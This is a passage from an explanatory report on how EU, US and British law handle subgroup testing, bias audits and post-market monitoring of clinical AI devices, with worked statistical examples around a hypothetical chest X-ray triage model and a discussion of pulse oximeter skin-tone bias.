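Suppose that a company's test set includes 40 patients from an ethnic minority who have a collapsed lung, and the model finds 36 of them. The sensitivity in that group is 90%. A common way to calculate the 95% confidence interval is Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

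With p = 0.9 and n = 40, the interval runs from 77% to 96%.

The result is good evidence that the model works to some extent in this group. The lower limit is above the 75% goal in the Disease X example but would fall short of an 80% goal. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval from 81% to 99%, which would meet the 80% goal. However, that formula is unreliable for small samples with results near 100%. The company should choose its method before seeing the data.

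The result doesn't show that the model works equally well for the minority and the majority. Suppose the model found 380 of 400 cases in the majority, or 95%. The observed gap is five points, but the 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about 2 points in the minority's favour to 18 points against it. A company could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant difference, even though the model might miss a much larger share of cases in the minority.

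A model that is clearly worse for the minority can also get this result by luck. If its true sensitivity in the group were 85%, it would miss 15% of cases, three times the majority's rate, but it would still find at least 36 of 40 cases about one time in four.

Testing more cases would narrow the interval, to between 87% and 93% if the model found 360 out of 400. But most patients don't have the disease. If 5% of the group's X-rays showed a collapsed lung, a company that took X-rays as they came would need about 800 from that group to get 40 cases, and 8,000 to get 400. Companies can reduce the work by selecting known cases from hospital archives, though these may be more obvious than the cases seen in practice.

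### Clinical evaluation and instructions in Europe

Under Article 61 of the MDR, a manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, collecting and assessing clinical data on whether the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. It must first write a plan that names the intended patient groups. The data may come from the manufacturer's own study, published research or, under strict conditions, an equivalent device. The manufacturer sets and justifies the level of evidence, but a notified body may disagree. New clinical investigations are normally required only for implants and Class III devices.

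The evaluation must therefore cover the device's intended patients, but Article 61 doesn't require a separate result for each group or set a maximum acceptable gap between groups. A notified body that wanted results by ethnicity could reasonably argue that an overall figure is not enough evidence for all the intended patients, but this depends on the assessor raising the point.

The AI Act will add two articles on accuracy in August 2028. Article 15, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum and doesn't mention patient groups. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

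Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers, such as hospitals, instructions that state the accuracy they can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific persons or groups on whom hospitals will use it, but only "when appropriate". The Act does not define that phrase. The provider first decides whether it applies, and a notified body can challenge the decision.

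A provider would struggle to use the words "when appropriate" to hide a gap it had already found. The instructions have to be complete and correct, and that qualifier doesn't apply to the duties to disclose known circumstances that affect accuracy and foreseeable risks to health or fundamental rights. If NeurocareAI sold CXRDetectAI in the EU under these rules, it would have to tell hospitals about the false alarms on Fujifilm machines. It would also have to disclose lower sensitivity in Black patients, because that would be a risk to health.

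Article 13 gives a provider more room to leave out subgroup results if it never tested for them. A provider without results by ethnicity can say that such figures would not be appropriate because its sample was too small. On its own, the article therefore gives companies a reason not to test. Article 10 counters this by requiring providers to examine their data for bias, and Annex IV does so by requiring them to document accuracy for specific groups, but the hospital doesn't see the Annex IV file. The Commission could also limit Articles 10 and 13 for medical devices under Article 2(13).

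### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Regulators have gone further towards explicit subgroup testing for pulse oximeters than for AI. Pulse oximeters shine red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimate the oxygen in the blood from how much light gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and a device that doesn't allow for this correctly can show a normal reading in a patient who is dangerously short of oxygen.

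In a 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples taken within minutes of each reading. At one hospital, when the oximeter showed a saturation of 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The hospital had recorded race rather than skin colour, so the study could not measure the effect of pigment directly.

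The FDA's 2013 guidance on oximeters recommended a study of at least ten healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin or 15% of the total, whichever was larger. A company could follow it and learn almost nothing about how the device performed in dark-skinned patients as a group. In January 2025, in the same week as the AI draft, the FDA proposed studies with 150 or more participants, at least a quarter of them from the group with the darkest skin. Companies would grade skin colour on a standard scale instead of relying on race, and check whether the difference in the device's average error between skin-tone groups stayed within a stated limit. This is close to a bias audit, although companies would do it before release and in volunteers.

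Progress since then has been slow. On its list for fiscal year 2026, the FDA marked the final oximeter guidance only as "Under Construction". Taylor reports that a year later the agency moved it up to the second tier, behind the guidance on AI.

Manufacturers have begun to advertise accuracy across skin tones. Medtronic promotes a newly cleared oximetry processor as more consistent for diverse patients. Philips won clearance in July 2026 for a sensor with an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026).

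That 1.6% is a root-mean-square error, which combines a device's average error with its random scatter:

(root-mean-square error)² = (average error)² + (scatter)²

A good overall figure can hide a gap between groups. For example, a hypothetical oximeter might have a scatter of 1.4 points in everyone, but an average error of zero for the 85% of readings that come from lighter-skinned people and an average error of two points too high for the 15% that come from dark-skinned people. Its overall error would be √(1.4² + 0.15 × 2²) = 1.6 points. Among dark-skinned people it would be 2.4 points, still within the limit of 3 that the 2013 guidance set for clip sensors. Philips's sensor may be equally accurate for everyone, but only separate figures for each skin-tone group could establish that.

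A sensor's error can carry over into any diagnosis based on its readings. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, used airflow to define breathing events and found that scoring based on oxygen readings identified roughly 20% fewer of them in Black than in White participants. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) notes that this could make sleep apnoea look milder than it is. The researchers could see the difference because they had airflow as a second measurement.

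The same problem can affect an AI model that uses oxygen readings, as many sepsis alerts do. Comparing results by ethnicity may not reveal it if the reference standard also relies on an oximeter.

### What the public summaries disclose

People outside the FDA depend largely on the summary that the agency publishes for most authorised devices. In a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. They found that 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, 81.6% did not report age, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results.

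Lunde (2026) searched for trials and publications on 1,357 devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. He linked 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time under a plan made public in advance. Twelve devices had posted trial results, and twelve had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses.

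The two reviews measured different things, so they don't show whether disclosure has improved. Neither shows that companies failed to test the remaining devices. For example, a device with evidence like CXRDetectAI's would not be among Lunde's 34 devices, because a test on stored images is not a prospective trial.

A company may also have given the FDA results by ethnicity that the public has never seen. Public summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and in a 510(k), a company can replace the summary with a statement that it will supply safety and effectiveness information on request. The FDA's draft would only partly fix this. Its list of what a public summary should contain includes the demographics of the training and test data but not specifically performance by subgroup, although the draft's labelling advice and sample summary do include it.

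A hospital choosing a product can't tell whether subgroup results are unpublished or the tests were never done, and the two problems need different remedies. The hospital can ask the company for results it already has, or a regulator can require their publication. If nobody did the test, someone has to find the patients needed to do it. Reviews of public documents can't establish how common each problem is, but the FDA could do so by comparing its own files with the public summaries.

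Less information is public in the EU. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. Manufacturers of AI tools in Classes IIa and IIb don't have to publish one, so outsiders could not repeat either review for most European products.

### Could better tests replace later audits?

If regulators made manufacturers test every important group thoroughly before release, the tests could find gaps before they harmed anyone, whereas an audit finds them after the model has already missed patients. Hundreds of hospitals could then avoid repeating the work, but only if the study included enough patients of every relevant kind, its patients and equipment resembled those in later use, nothing important changed afterwards, and the test measured the errors that matter.

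Including enough patients is feasible for a few broad groups, as the oximeter proposal shows, but soon becomes impractical for combinations of groups. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and six makes of scanner form 240 combinations. With 40 cases of disease in each, a company would need 9,600 cases, and at a prevalence of 5% it would have to collect 192,000 X-rays to find them. It could collect fewer by using statistical models that pool information across groups, but these models assume that the groups behave similarly in some respects. Routine use at many hospitals produces X-rays on this scale anyway.

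Lunde blames the shortage of rigorous studies partly on weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several centres. If stricter testing requirements led small companies to give up or wait years for enough patients, people who would have benefited from an imperfect tool would go without it.

The assumption that test patients resemble later ones is weaker for AI than for oximeters. Skin pigment absorbs light the same way in every hospital, so a good laboratory study of a sensor should remain informative elsewhere. An AI model's output can depend on the make of scanner, as CXRDetectAI's did, on how staff position patients, or on the mix of diseases. If the manufacturer's study didn't include a hospital's machines, the hospital can't tell from the study how well the program will perform there.

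The assumption with the least support is that conditions will stay stable after release. A manufacturer can lock the model, but it can't stop a hospital from replacing its scanners or serving a new population. The FDA says in its draft that testing before release may not completely control the risks of AI devices, because the conditions of use can change. A hospital where little changes could reasonably audit less often.

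Whether a test measures the right errors depends on the reference standard and on how doctors use the output. Better reference standards and reader studies would help, though doctors may act differently when they know they are being observed. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking how to evaluate generative AI devices before release.

Better testing before release would make later audits smaller. If a manufacturer had shown similar sensitivity across large ethnic groups, with 400 cases from each, a hospital could put less effort into repeating that comparison and more into testing the model on its own scanners, portable X-rays and the patients the study left out.

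## What manufacturers must monitor after release

Manufacturers have to keep checking a clinical AI model after selling it. In the EU and Great Britain, the law requires a written surveillance plan and regular reports. In the United States, most manufacturers mainly have to deal properly with the problems they hear about. None of these laws expressly requires manufacturers to repeat their subgroup tests on patients in routine care, but there is a good argument that EU law will require this for many models from August 2028.

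### Surveillance under European device law

Article 83 of the MDR requires manufacturers to have a post-market surveillance system for every device. They must gather data on quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically" throughout the device's life, so they can't just wait for complaints. They use the results to update their risk assessment, clinical evaluation and instructions, and to decide whether anything needs correcting.

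Article 84 requires a written plan, and Annex III lists its contents. The plan must cover information from incident records, scientific literature, registers, users' feedback and public information about similar devices. It must also set "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. A bias audit also needs a threshold for action, but the annex lets the manufacturer choose the indicator. NeurocareAI could choose overall sensitivity and promise to act if it fell below 80%. If the program caught 95% of collapsed lungs in men and 70% in women, with equal numbers of cases in each, overall sensitivity would be 82.5% and the plan would not require the company to act.

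The plan must include post-market clinical follow-up, or explain why the device doesn't need it. Part B of Annex XIV describes this follow-up as collecting clinical data from actual use to confirm that the device still performs safely and to find new risks. The manufacturer may use general methods, such as users' feedback and literature searches, or specific ones, such as a patient register or a new study. It must justify its choice and give a timetable. For CXRDetectAI, a useful study would compare a year of tags with the radiologists' final reports. A literature search would cost less but probably find little, since Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for only twelve of 1,357 American AI devices.

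Manufacturers of Class I devices write a short surveillance report under Article 85 and update it when necessary. Article 86 requires a fuller periodic safety update report at least every year for Classes IIb and III and at least every two years for Class IIa. This report gives the manufacturer's conclusions on benefits and risks, the main findings of the clinical follow-up, the volume of sales, and an estimate of the size and "other characteristics" of the population using the device. The notified body reviews the reports on Class III devices. It can also see the reports on other software, but the public can't. The IVDR has similar rules for tests on samples.

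The population estimate is the closest these articles come to mentioning patient groups. Suppose a model catches 95% of cases in patients under 80 but only 80% of cases in older patients. If older patients made up 10% of cases in the original study, overall sensitivity was 93.5%. If they make up 30% in practice, it falls to 90.5%, even though sensitivity within each age group is unchanged. A manufacturer that noticed it had more older patients would have a reason to check results by age, but the MDR does not expressly require it to.

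A notified body must check at least once a year that the manufacturer is applying its surveillance plan. If NeurocareAI had included a comparison of men and women in its plan, the notified body could insist that the company carry it out. Otherwise, the notified body would have to argue for it from the regulation's general wording.

### What Article 72 of the AI Act adds

From August 2028, manufacturers of high-risk AI devices must also have a post-market monitoring system under Article 72 of the AI Act. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The MDR requires similar monitoring, but for a different purpose. Under the AI Act, the data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on bias.

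Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For instance, a hospital might feed CXRDetectAI's tags into another program that assigns X-rays to radiologists. Even if each program works well alone, patients could wait too long because of how the second one handles the first one's mistakes.

Article 12 should make some of the data easier to get, because it requires high-risk systems to automatically record events relevant to monitoring. But these logs may not be enough to measure bias. Suppose they show that CXRDetectAI flags 10% of men's X-rays and 8% of women's. The program may be missing ill women, or fewer of the women may be ill. To find out, NeurocareAI would need the radiologists' final reports, which are in the hospitals' records. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and does not itself oblige hospitals to share those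 reports.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan, through an implementing act, by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can depart from guidance more easily, but most will probably use the template anyway. If the template has a space for results by patient group and a company leaves it blank, its notified body will probably ask why.

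Article 72(4) lets device manufacturers keep a single plan by using the template to add the AI Act's elements to their MDR plan, provided that the result gives an equivalent level of protection. Merging the plans could help with bias, because only Article 72 connects monitoring to bias, but it lacks the MDR's thresholds and reporting dates. However, a company might just add a paragraph about AI to a plan that relies on complaints, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept that as equivalent.

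### Does EU law already require repeated bias audits?

The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Article 72 requires the provider to check throughout the system's life that it still complies with the high-risk requirements.
2. Those requirements include Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data and Article 15 on accuracy.
3. Whether a system complies with these articles depends partly on how well it works for different groups of patients.
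4. The provider must therefore recheck subgroup performance while the model is in use.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data that would "allow" them to evaluate whether a system still complies. This implies that they must also carry out the evaluation, since there would be little point in analysing the data if they never used it to decide whether the system complied. Article 72(1) also says that monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A small company could reasonably argue that comparing 240 combinations of sex, age, ethnicity and scanner every year is too much for a tool that only reorders a radiologist's worklist, but it would struggle to argue the same about comparing men with women.

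The second premise is true today, but the Commission could weaken it. Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for devices, but not those in Article 72. If it limited one of Articles 9 to 15, providers would have less to check under Article 72. Article 9 seems the most likely candidate, because the MDR already has detailed rules on risk management. Limiting it would badly damage the argument, since Article 9 is the strongest of the three articles in the second premise. The Commission could do this only if device law protected patients at least as well, so one could then argue that the MDR's own rules on risk must cover unequal risks between groups.

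The third premise is the hardest to defend, and its support varies by article. Article 10 supports it least. It sets criteria for training, validation and testing data, all of which exist before release. Installing the model at another hospital doesn't change the training data, so the provider seems to have nothing to recheck under Article 10 until it retrains the model or builds a new test set.

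The training data must be representative of the patients on whom hospitals will use the system. Checking this requires only a comparison of the two populations, which a provider can make without measuring the system's errors. If monitoring shows that 30% of patients are over 80, but only 3% of those in the training data were, the data may never have met the standard.

Article 15 applies after release because it requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". But it doesn't mention patient groups, and a model that always catches 95% of cases in men and 80% in women is consistent over time. The article mentions bias only for systems that continue to learn after release, whose providers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement doesn't cover a locked model such as VUNO's, which doesn't continue to learn.

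Article 9 supports the premise much better, because it treats risk management as a continuing process and requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data. If a model misses more collapsed lungs in women than in men, that is a risk to women's health, and the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. It can't make these judgments from an overall average.

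The main objection is that Article 9(8) requires testing against predefined metrics and thresholds only during development and before the system goes on the market. A provider could say that it evaluates later risks by reading complaints. That would be reasonable for faults that users notice, such as crashes, but users rarely notice a difference in error rates.

Articles 11 and 13, in the same part of the Act, also support the argument. Article 11 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation up to date, and under Annex IV this includes accuracy for specific groups, as applicable. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be correct. Suppose NeurocareAI's instructions gave a specificity of 81% on Fujifilm machines, but the true figure in European hospitals was 65%. The instructions would be wrong, and the company could find this out only by measuring again. Awkwardly, a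 company that published more subgroup results before release would have more to recheck afterwards.

A provider that has found a gap, has reason to suspect one, or has published figures for particular groups therefore very probably has to recheck those groups. Article 9 can plausibly be read as requiring providers to compare all the main patient groups, whatever they knew beforehand, but that reading is not certain. Even on that reading, the Act sets no interval between checks, no measure and no maximum gap, and it exempts many older models. The MDR can supply some of what is missing. NeurocareAI could meet both laws with a merged plan like the following, whose entries are invented.

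| Part of the plan | Legal basis | Entry for CXRDetectAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | MDR Article 83, AI Act Article 72 | Tags and radiologists' final reports from 12 hospitals |
| Groups | AI Act Articles 9, 11 and 13, if the argument holds | Sex, age band, make of scanner, and ethnicity where hospitals record it |
| Threshold | MDR Annex III | Investigate if sensitivity in a group is five points lower than in other patients |
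| Timing | MDR Article 86 | Once a year, with the results in the periodic safety update report |

### American complaint files and surveillance orders

Every American manufacturer of a device like CXRDetectAI must have a procedure for handling complaints. The federal quality regulation, which has incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026, defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken report that alleges a deficiency in a device's performance or safety, among other things. The manufacturer must evaluate each complaint and record the device, the person complaining, the problem and the response. The record doesn't have to include the patient's sex, age or ethnicity.

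Complaints are poor evidence of bias even when the manufacturer handles them well. Suppose a hospital sees 100 men and 100 women with collapsed lungs in a year, and the program misses 5 of the men and 15 of the women. If staff report one miss in ten, the manufacturer can expect about two complaints, far too few to reveal a pattern. Staff might report even fewer of a triage tool's misses, because a radiologist still reads the X-ray later and finds the collapsed lung.

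Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to conduct additional surveillance of a Class II or III device if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, if the FDA expects significant use in children, if the device stays in the body for more than a year, or if it supports life outside a healthcare facility. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin surveillance within 15 months. The FDA can generally require up to 36 months of surveillance, or longer if the manufacturer agrees.

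A tool that misses collapsed lungs could plausibly meet the test of serious consequences, and the FDA could ask for results by patient group in the surveillance plan. But the FDA has to choose to issue an order for each device, and it usually does so because it already suspects a problem. Its best-known orders, for metal-on-metal hip implants in 2011, vaginal mesh in 2012 and duodenoscopes (used to examine the upper intestine) in 2015, all followed reports of injuries or infections. A gap in error rates between patient groups won't lead to such reports if nobody has measured it.

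The FDA can also attach conditions when it authorises a device. With premarket approval, it can require continuing studies and periodic reports, but only 21 of the 1,614 AI authorisations on its list were premarket approvals. In a De Novo decision, it can set special controls that include post-market surveillance or a patient register.

In January 2024, the FDA issued a De Novo decision authorising DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses light and an algorithm to assess suspicious skin lesions. The agency required the manufacturer to test the device further after release in patients representative of the US population, including groups that had few melanomas in the original studies because the disease is rarer in them. This comes close to a compulsory bias audit of a deployed model, and it shows that the FDA can require such a test without a new law, at least for some devices.

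The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance includes performance monitoring as a voluntary option for controlling risk. A company that chooses this option should describe its plan when it applies for authorisation. The plan should cover how the company will detect changes in performance, look for causes such as a change in patient demographics, correct problems, and tell users about them.

A predetermined change control plan can bind a company more tightly. If NeurocareAI's plan committed it to comparing sensitivity in men and women before releasing a retrained version, it would have to make that comparison to use the plan to avoid a new application. But a company would not have to make the comparison if it never retrained its model.

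### Where the American argument stops

A similar argument to the European one might be made in the US, starting from intended use. CXRDetectAI is meant for adults of both sexes, so it should be safe and effective for both. In its draft, the FDA treats bias as something that can affect safety and effectiveness. NeurocareAI therefore ought to find out whether its program misses more collapsed lungs in women, because otherwise it doesn't know whether the device is still safe and effective for half of its intended patients.

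American law has no equivalent of Article 72 that turns "ought to find out" into a duty to measure. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that, under the quality regulation, a design change triggers verification after release. If a hospital replaces its scanners and a locked model becomes less accurate, the manufacturer hasn't changed the design, so it doesn't have to verify anything. The nearest thing to a general duty is the ISO 13485 requirement to gather feedback after production and analyse trends, which a manufacturer could probably meet with customer surveys and complaint statistics.

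The FDA can require subgroup tests after release for a single product through a section 522 order, or for a type of product through a special control. The regulation on triage software already requires tests on important cohorts, but as part of design validation, before release. About 96% of AI authorisations came through the 510(k) route, where the FDA has no general power to impose the kind of conditions it can attach to a premarket approval. For most AI devices, then, the company has a good reason to repeat its subgroup tests after release but is not obliged to.

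### Surveillance in Great Britain

New surveillance rules have applied in Great Britain since 16 June 2025. Like the MDR, they require a written plan for every device and periodic safety update reports for Class IIa and above. They also cover devices that carry the EU's CE mark. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. The British rules do not appear to require a comparison between patient groups, and Article 72 of the AI Act can't be used to argue for one because the Act doesn't apply in Great Britain.

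The risk classes also differ because Great Britain still classifies software under rules older than the MDR. Those rules leave much diagnostic and triage software in Class I, where manufacturers write a simpler surveillance report. The reforms the MHRA planned for 2026 mainly concern the stage before release, and include stricter classes for software and greater reliance on foreign approvals. Products moved to a higher class would also come under the fuller reporting rules.

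The MHRA has looked at monitoring more directly in its AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to explore regulatory problems. One of the first participants was a service from the British company Newton's Tree that tracks how AI tools perform in hospitals. A national commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 has also asked for evidence on how to detect problems quickly as AI systems change. The commission could recommend subgroup monitoring, but this would need legislation or guidance to take effect.

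### How the FDA's thinking has moved

The FDA has become more interested in how AI devices perform after release. In November 2024, members of its Digital Health Advisory Committee suggested reviewing chat transcripts periodically and creating a central database of errors, RAPS reported. On 30 September 2025, the agency asked the public to share practical experience of measuring the devices' performance in real use. The topics included metrics, data sources, monitoring tools and what should trigger a reassessment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

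Many AI devices on the American market have been tested mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA noted that such tests can give a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions, Medical Device Network reported. The FDA's request for input paid particular attention to drift, including changes in inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. A focus on drift would not help patients for whom a model had worked badly from the start.

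In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) said existing device frameworks did not yet fully account for model bias and drift. It asked for standards that would require vendors and developers to measure performance after deployment, in proportion to the risk. The AHA has an interest in this, since its members would otherwise have to do more of the measuring. But a manufacturer can combine data from many hospitals, which no single hospital can do.

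In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asked whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes three ways manufacturers could monitor a device: periodically repeating the benchmark tests from before release, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asked whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

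Repeating the benchmarks looks like the most promising way to detect bias. Subgroup performance is one of ten elements that the FDA proposes to benchmark, and it covers dialects, accents and literacy levels as well as demographics. A manufacturer that repeated this part of the test every year could discover, for example, that a supplier's update to the underlying language model had made a device worse at understanding people with a strong accent. But a benchmark uses the same cases each time, so it can't show that a hospital's patients differ from those in the test.

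Clinicians who review real cases could notice such a difference, but only with a large sample. Suppose they review 500 outputs every three months, and 25 of them (5%) concern patients from one ethnic group. If the error rate for that group is 4%, they can expect to find one error, and if the rate doubles they can expect two. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. For this method to detect bias, the FDA would have to ask for larger samples from small groups.

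Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices authorised, strongly supports trading evidence before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model in one population, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues after release and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would gain from easier authorisation, but its argument is serious, particularly for small patient groups from which a company can't recruit enough people beforehand.

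The FDA risks giving up evidence before release and then failing to get it afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, says the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new powers, while those on testing before release seem to fit the existing process. She adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to fill gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She suggests that if the agency accepted it for generative AI, it might take a similar approach to other devices.

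The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their devices and supported predetermined change control plans. The group also asked federal and state authorities to jointly run "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA might end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". A company that reported its own results would have little incentive to look for a gap between groups unless the FDA specified which ones to compare.

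None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal rules could be months or years away. It notes that key guidance came years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, published in 2019. The agency may move faster this time, since Taylor reports that it plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year.

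### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also begun to arrange some monitoring itself. On 3 December 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals and analyse more than 12 months of post-deployment data, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It will publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports.

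ECRI has not yet said which hospitals will take part, and recruitment runs until March 2027. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or contract value when he discussed the project in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). If hospitals volunteer, the group may contain more large teaching hospitals with good data systems than small rural ones, and the results could look better than they would across the country.

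It is also unclear whether ECRI will publish results by patient group. Yesil describes the aim as catching drift and integration errors, and doesn't mention subgroups. Schabacker did tell buyers that performance can vary with skin colour and that they should ask whose data a company used. But a dashboard with one accuracy figure for each device wouldn't show differences between groups, and neither do the overall figures in FDA summaries.

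The project could collect enough cases to make up for the small numbers at single hospitals. Suppose each hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1% show a collapsed lung, and a tenth of those come from patients in one ethnic minority. One hospital would have 20 such cases a year, and 20 hospitals would have 400, enough for a fairly precise estimate of the program's sensitivity in that group. The hospitals would have to use the same version of the program and supply each patient's ethnicity and the radiologist's findings along with the program's tags.

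## What hospitals must check in the models they use

European and American law both give hospitals some duties to check the models they use, but neither expressly requires them to compare how well a model works for different patient groups. Hospitals hold the records needed for that comparison. A radiologist's final report shows whether a model missed a collapsed lung, and the patient's file may record sex, age and ethnicity.

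### Article 26 of the AI Act

Article 26 covers every deployer of a high-risk system. A hospital that uses an emergency triage model will have to comply from December 2027, and one that uses CXRDetectAI from August 2028, unless the model is old enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules.

Article 26, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, first requires hospitals to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. CXRDetectAI is for adults, so a hospital would have to stop its image archive from sending children's X-rays to the program. The same duty could make a bias test compulsory. If NeurocareAI's instructions told hospitals to compare sensitivity in men and women once a year, a hospital that didn't would probably breach the article. But a company selling a product has little reason to give its customers that work.

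The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For CXRDetectAI, these would naturally be radiologists, who already read every X-ray. Authority is easy to overlook. Health Data Management advises hospitals to decide in advance who may override a tool, who may suspend it across a unit and who may switch it back on. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI doubts that a nominal human check offers much protection, because the hospital can't learn from a brief glance at an image how often reviewers catch serious errors. Oversight is even weaker against bias, because a radiologist who finds one woman's collapsed lung two hours late would have to count many late diagnoses to notice that most were in women.

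Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. This duty presumably covers all the data the hospital feeds into the system, since one patient's X-ray can't be representative on its own. It matters more for a sepsis alert than for an X-ray tool. If nurses on a geriatric ward record blood pressure every eight hours and nurses elsewhere record it every hour, the model will use less recent readings for the geriatric patients and may warn too late. A hospital can detect this difference by comparing how often each ward takes readings, without measuring the model's errors.

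The duty closest to a bias audit is in paragraph 5, which requires hospitals to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". What they must monitor therefore depends largely on what the manufacturer chose to publish. If the instructions give a sensitivity for women, a hospital could hardly claim to monitor on that basis without ever looking at results in women, but if they give only an overall figure, it could reasonably check only that.

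Hospitals must also, "where relevant", inform providers in accordance with Article 72. This duty gives NeurocareAI a stronger argument for requesting radiologists' reports than Article 72 alone, which mentions only data that deployers "may" provide. But informing a company more naturally means telling it about a problem than sending it a year of X-ray results.

If a hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. A hospital that never compares the system's performance for men and women is unlikely to find such a reason. The rule therefore gives hospitals some incentive not to make the comparison, particularly if they depend on the tool.

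Finally, hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them. Six months is too short for an audit of a rare condition. A hospital that sees 20 collapsed lungs a year among patients from an ethnic minority would have logs for about ten of them at the six-month minimum. If the program found nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 60% to 98%. The Act allows hospitals to keep logs for as long as the system's purpose justifies, subject to data protection law, so a hospital that plans an audit should decide how long to keep them before the first ones expire.

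A hospital that uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about patients must tell them it is doing so, but Article 26 does not require this for systems that are high-risk only as devices. If data protection law requires an impact assessment, as it often will for large-scale use of health data, the hospital must use the manufacturer's instructions to write it. The assessment must consider risks to patients' rights, including discrimination, for devices as well as triage systems.

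### When a hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a hospital takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if an emergency department started using a general-purpose chatbot to rank waiting patients by urgency, the hospital would very likely become the provider of a high-risk triage system and would have to examine the system's data for bias.

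The chatbot's maker would have to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and by giving access for testing. It can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, and many makers will presumably do so. The hospital would then have to meet all the duties with very little information about the chatbot.

A hospital that retrains a bought model on its own patients' data also risks becoming the provider, even if it only wanted to narrow a gap between patient groups. The risk is smaller if the manufacturer planned for local retraining in its conformity assessment, because a planned change is not a substantial modification. Hospitals that build a model for their own use are providers from the start.

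### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, but only for systems listed in Annex III. Most AI medical devices, including CXRDetectAI, are high-risk because they fall under medical-device law instead, so a hospital that installs CXRDetectAI doesn't have to write one.

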